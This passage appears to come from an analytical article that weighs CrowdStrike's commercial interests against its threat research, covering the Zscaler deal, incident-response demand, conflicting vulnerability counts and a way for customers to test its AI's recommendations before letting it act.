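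The advice to use a single platform matters more commercially. Kurtz attributed the quarter's growth to customers who "consolidated on the Falcon platform". The $43.9 billion stock deal for Zscaler is a bet that more customers will do the same. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, describes it as part of the company's effort to gain a larger role in securing AI agents. Regulators still have to approve the deal.

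The results also suggest that AI hasn't replaced human experts. According to Thoelcke, Kurtz told CNBC that demand for incident response was at a high point across the industry and that customers without a contract had to wait in line. Those customers would have less reason to wait if AI could already handle serious break-ins by itself.

CrowdStrike's defenders can fairly reply that a commercial interest doesn't make a finding false. The company sees attacks on its customers that no university or government agency sees, and its research has to be funded somehow. It has also published findings that don't help it sell its products, such as the 4% growth in intrusions and its judgment that LAMEHUG was no more effective than ordinary malware. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no commercial interest, agrees that AI is making attacks faster and more numerous.

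That agreement is about the threat, not the product, and it doesn't make all of the company's numbers reliable. In the CNBC interview, Kurtz said that discovered vulnerabilities had risen from 4,000 to 17,000 in a year. According to Expert Insights, CrowdStrike's own August figures were 43,000 published flaws so far in 2026, up 62%. Kurtz must have been counting something narrower, and the size of the increase depends heavily on what he counted.

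A customer can test the defensive claims without access to CrowdStrike's data. For a month, the AI could recommend actions without carrying them out, while the customer's analysts judge the same alerts without seeing the recommendations. Unannounced staged attacks would show what both miss. The customer would then have error rates for its own network before letting the software disconnect anything.
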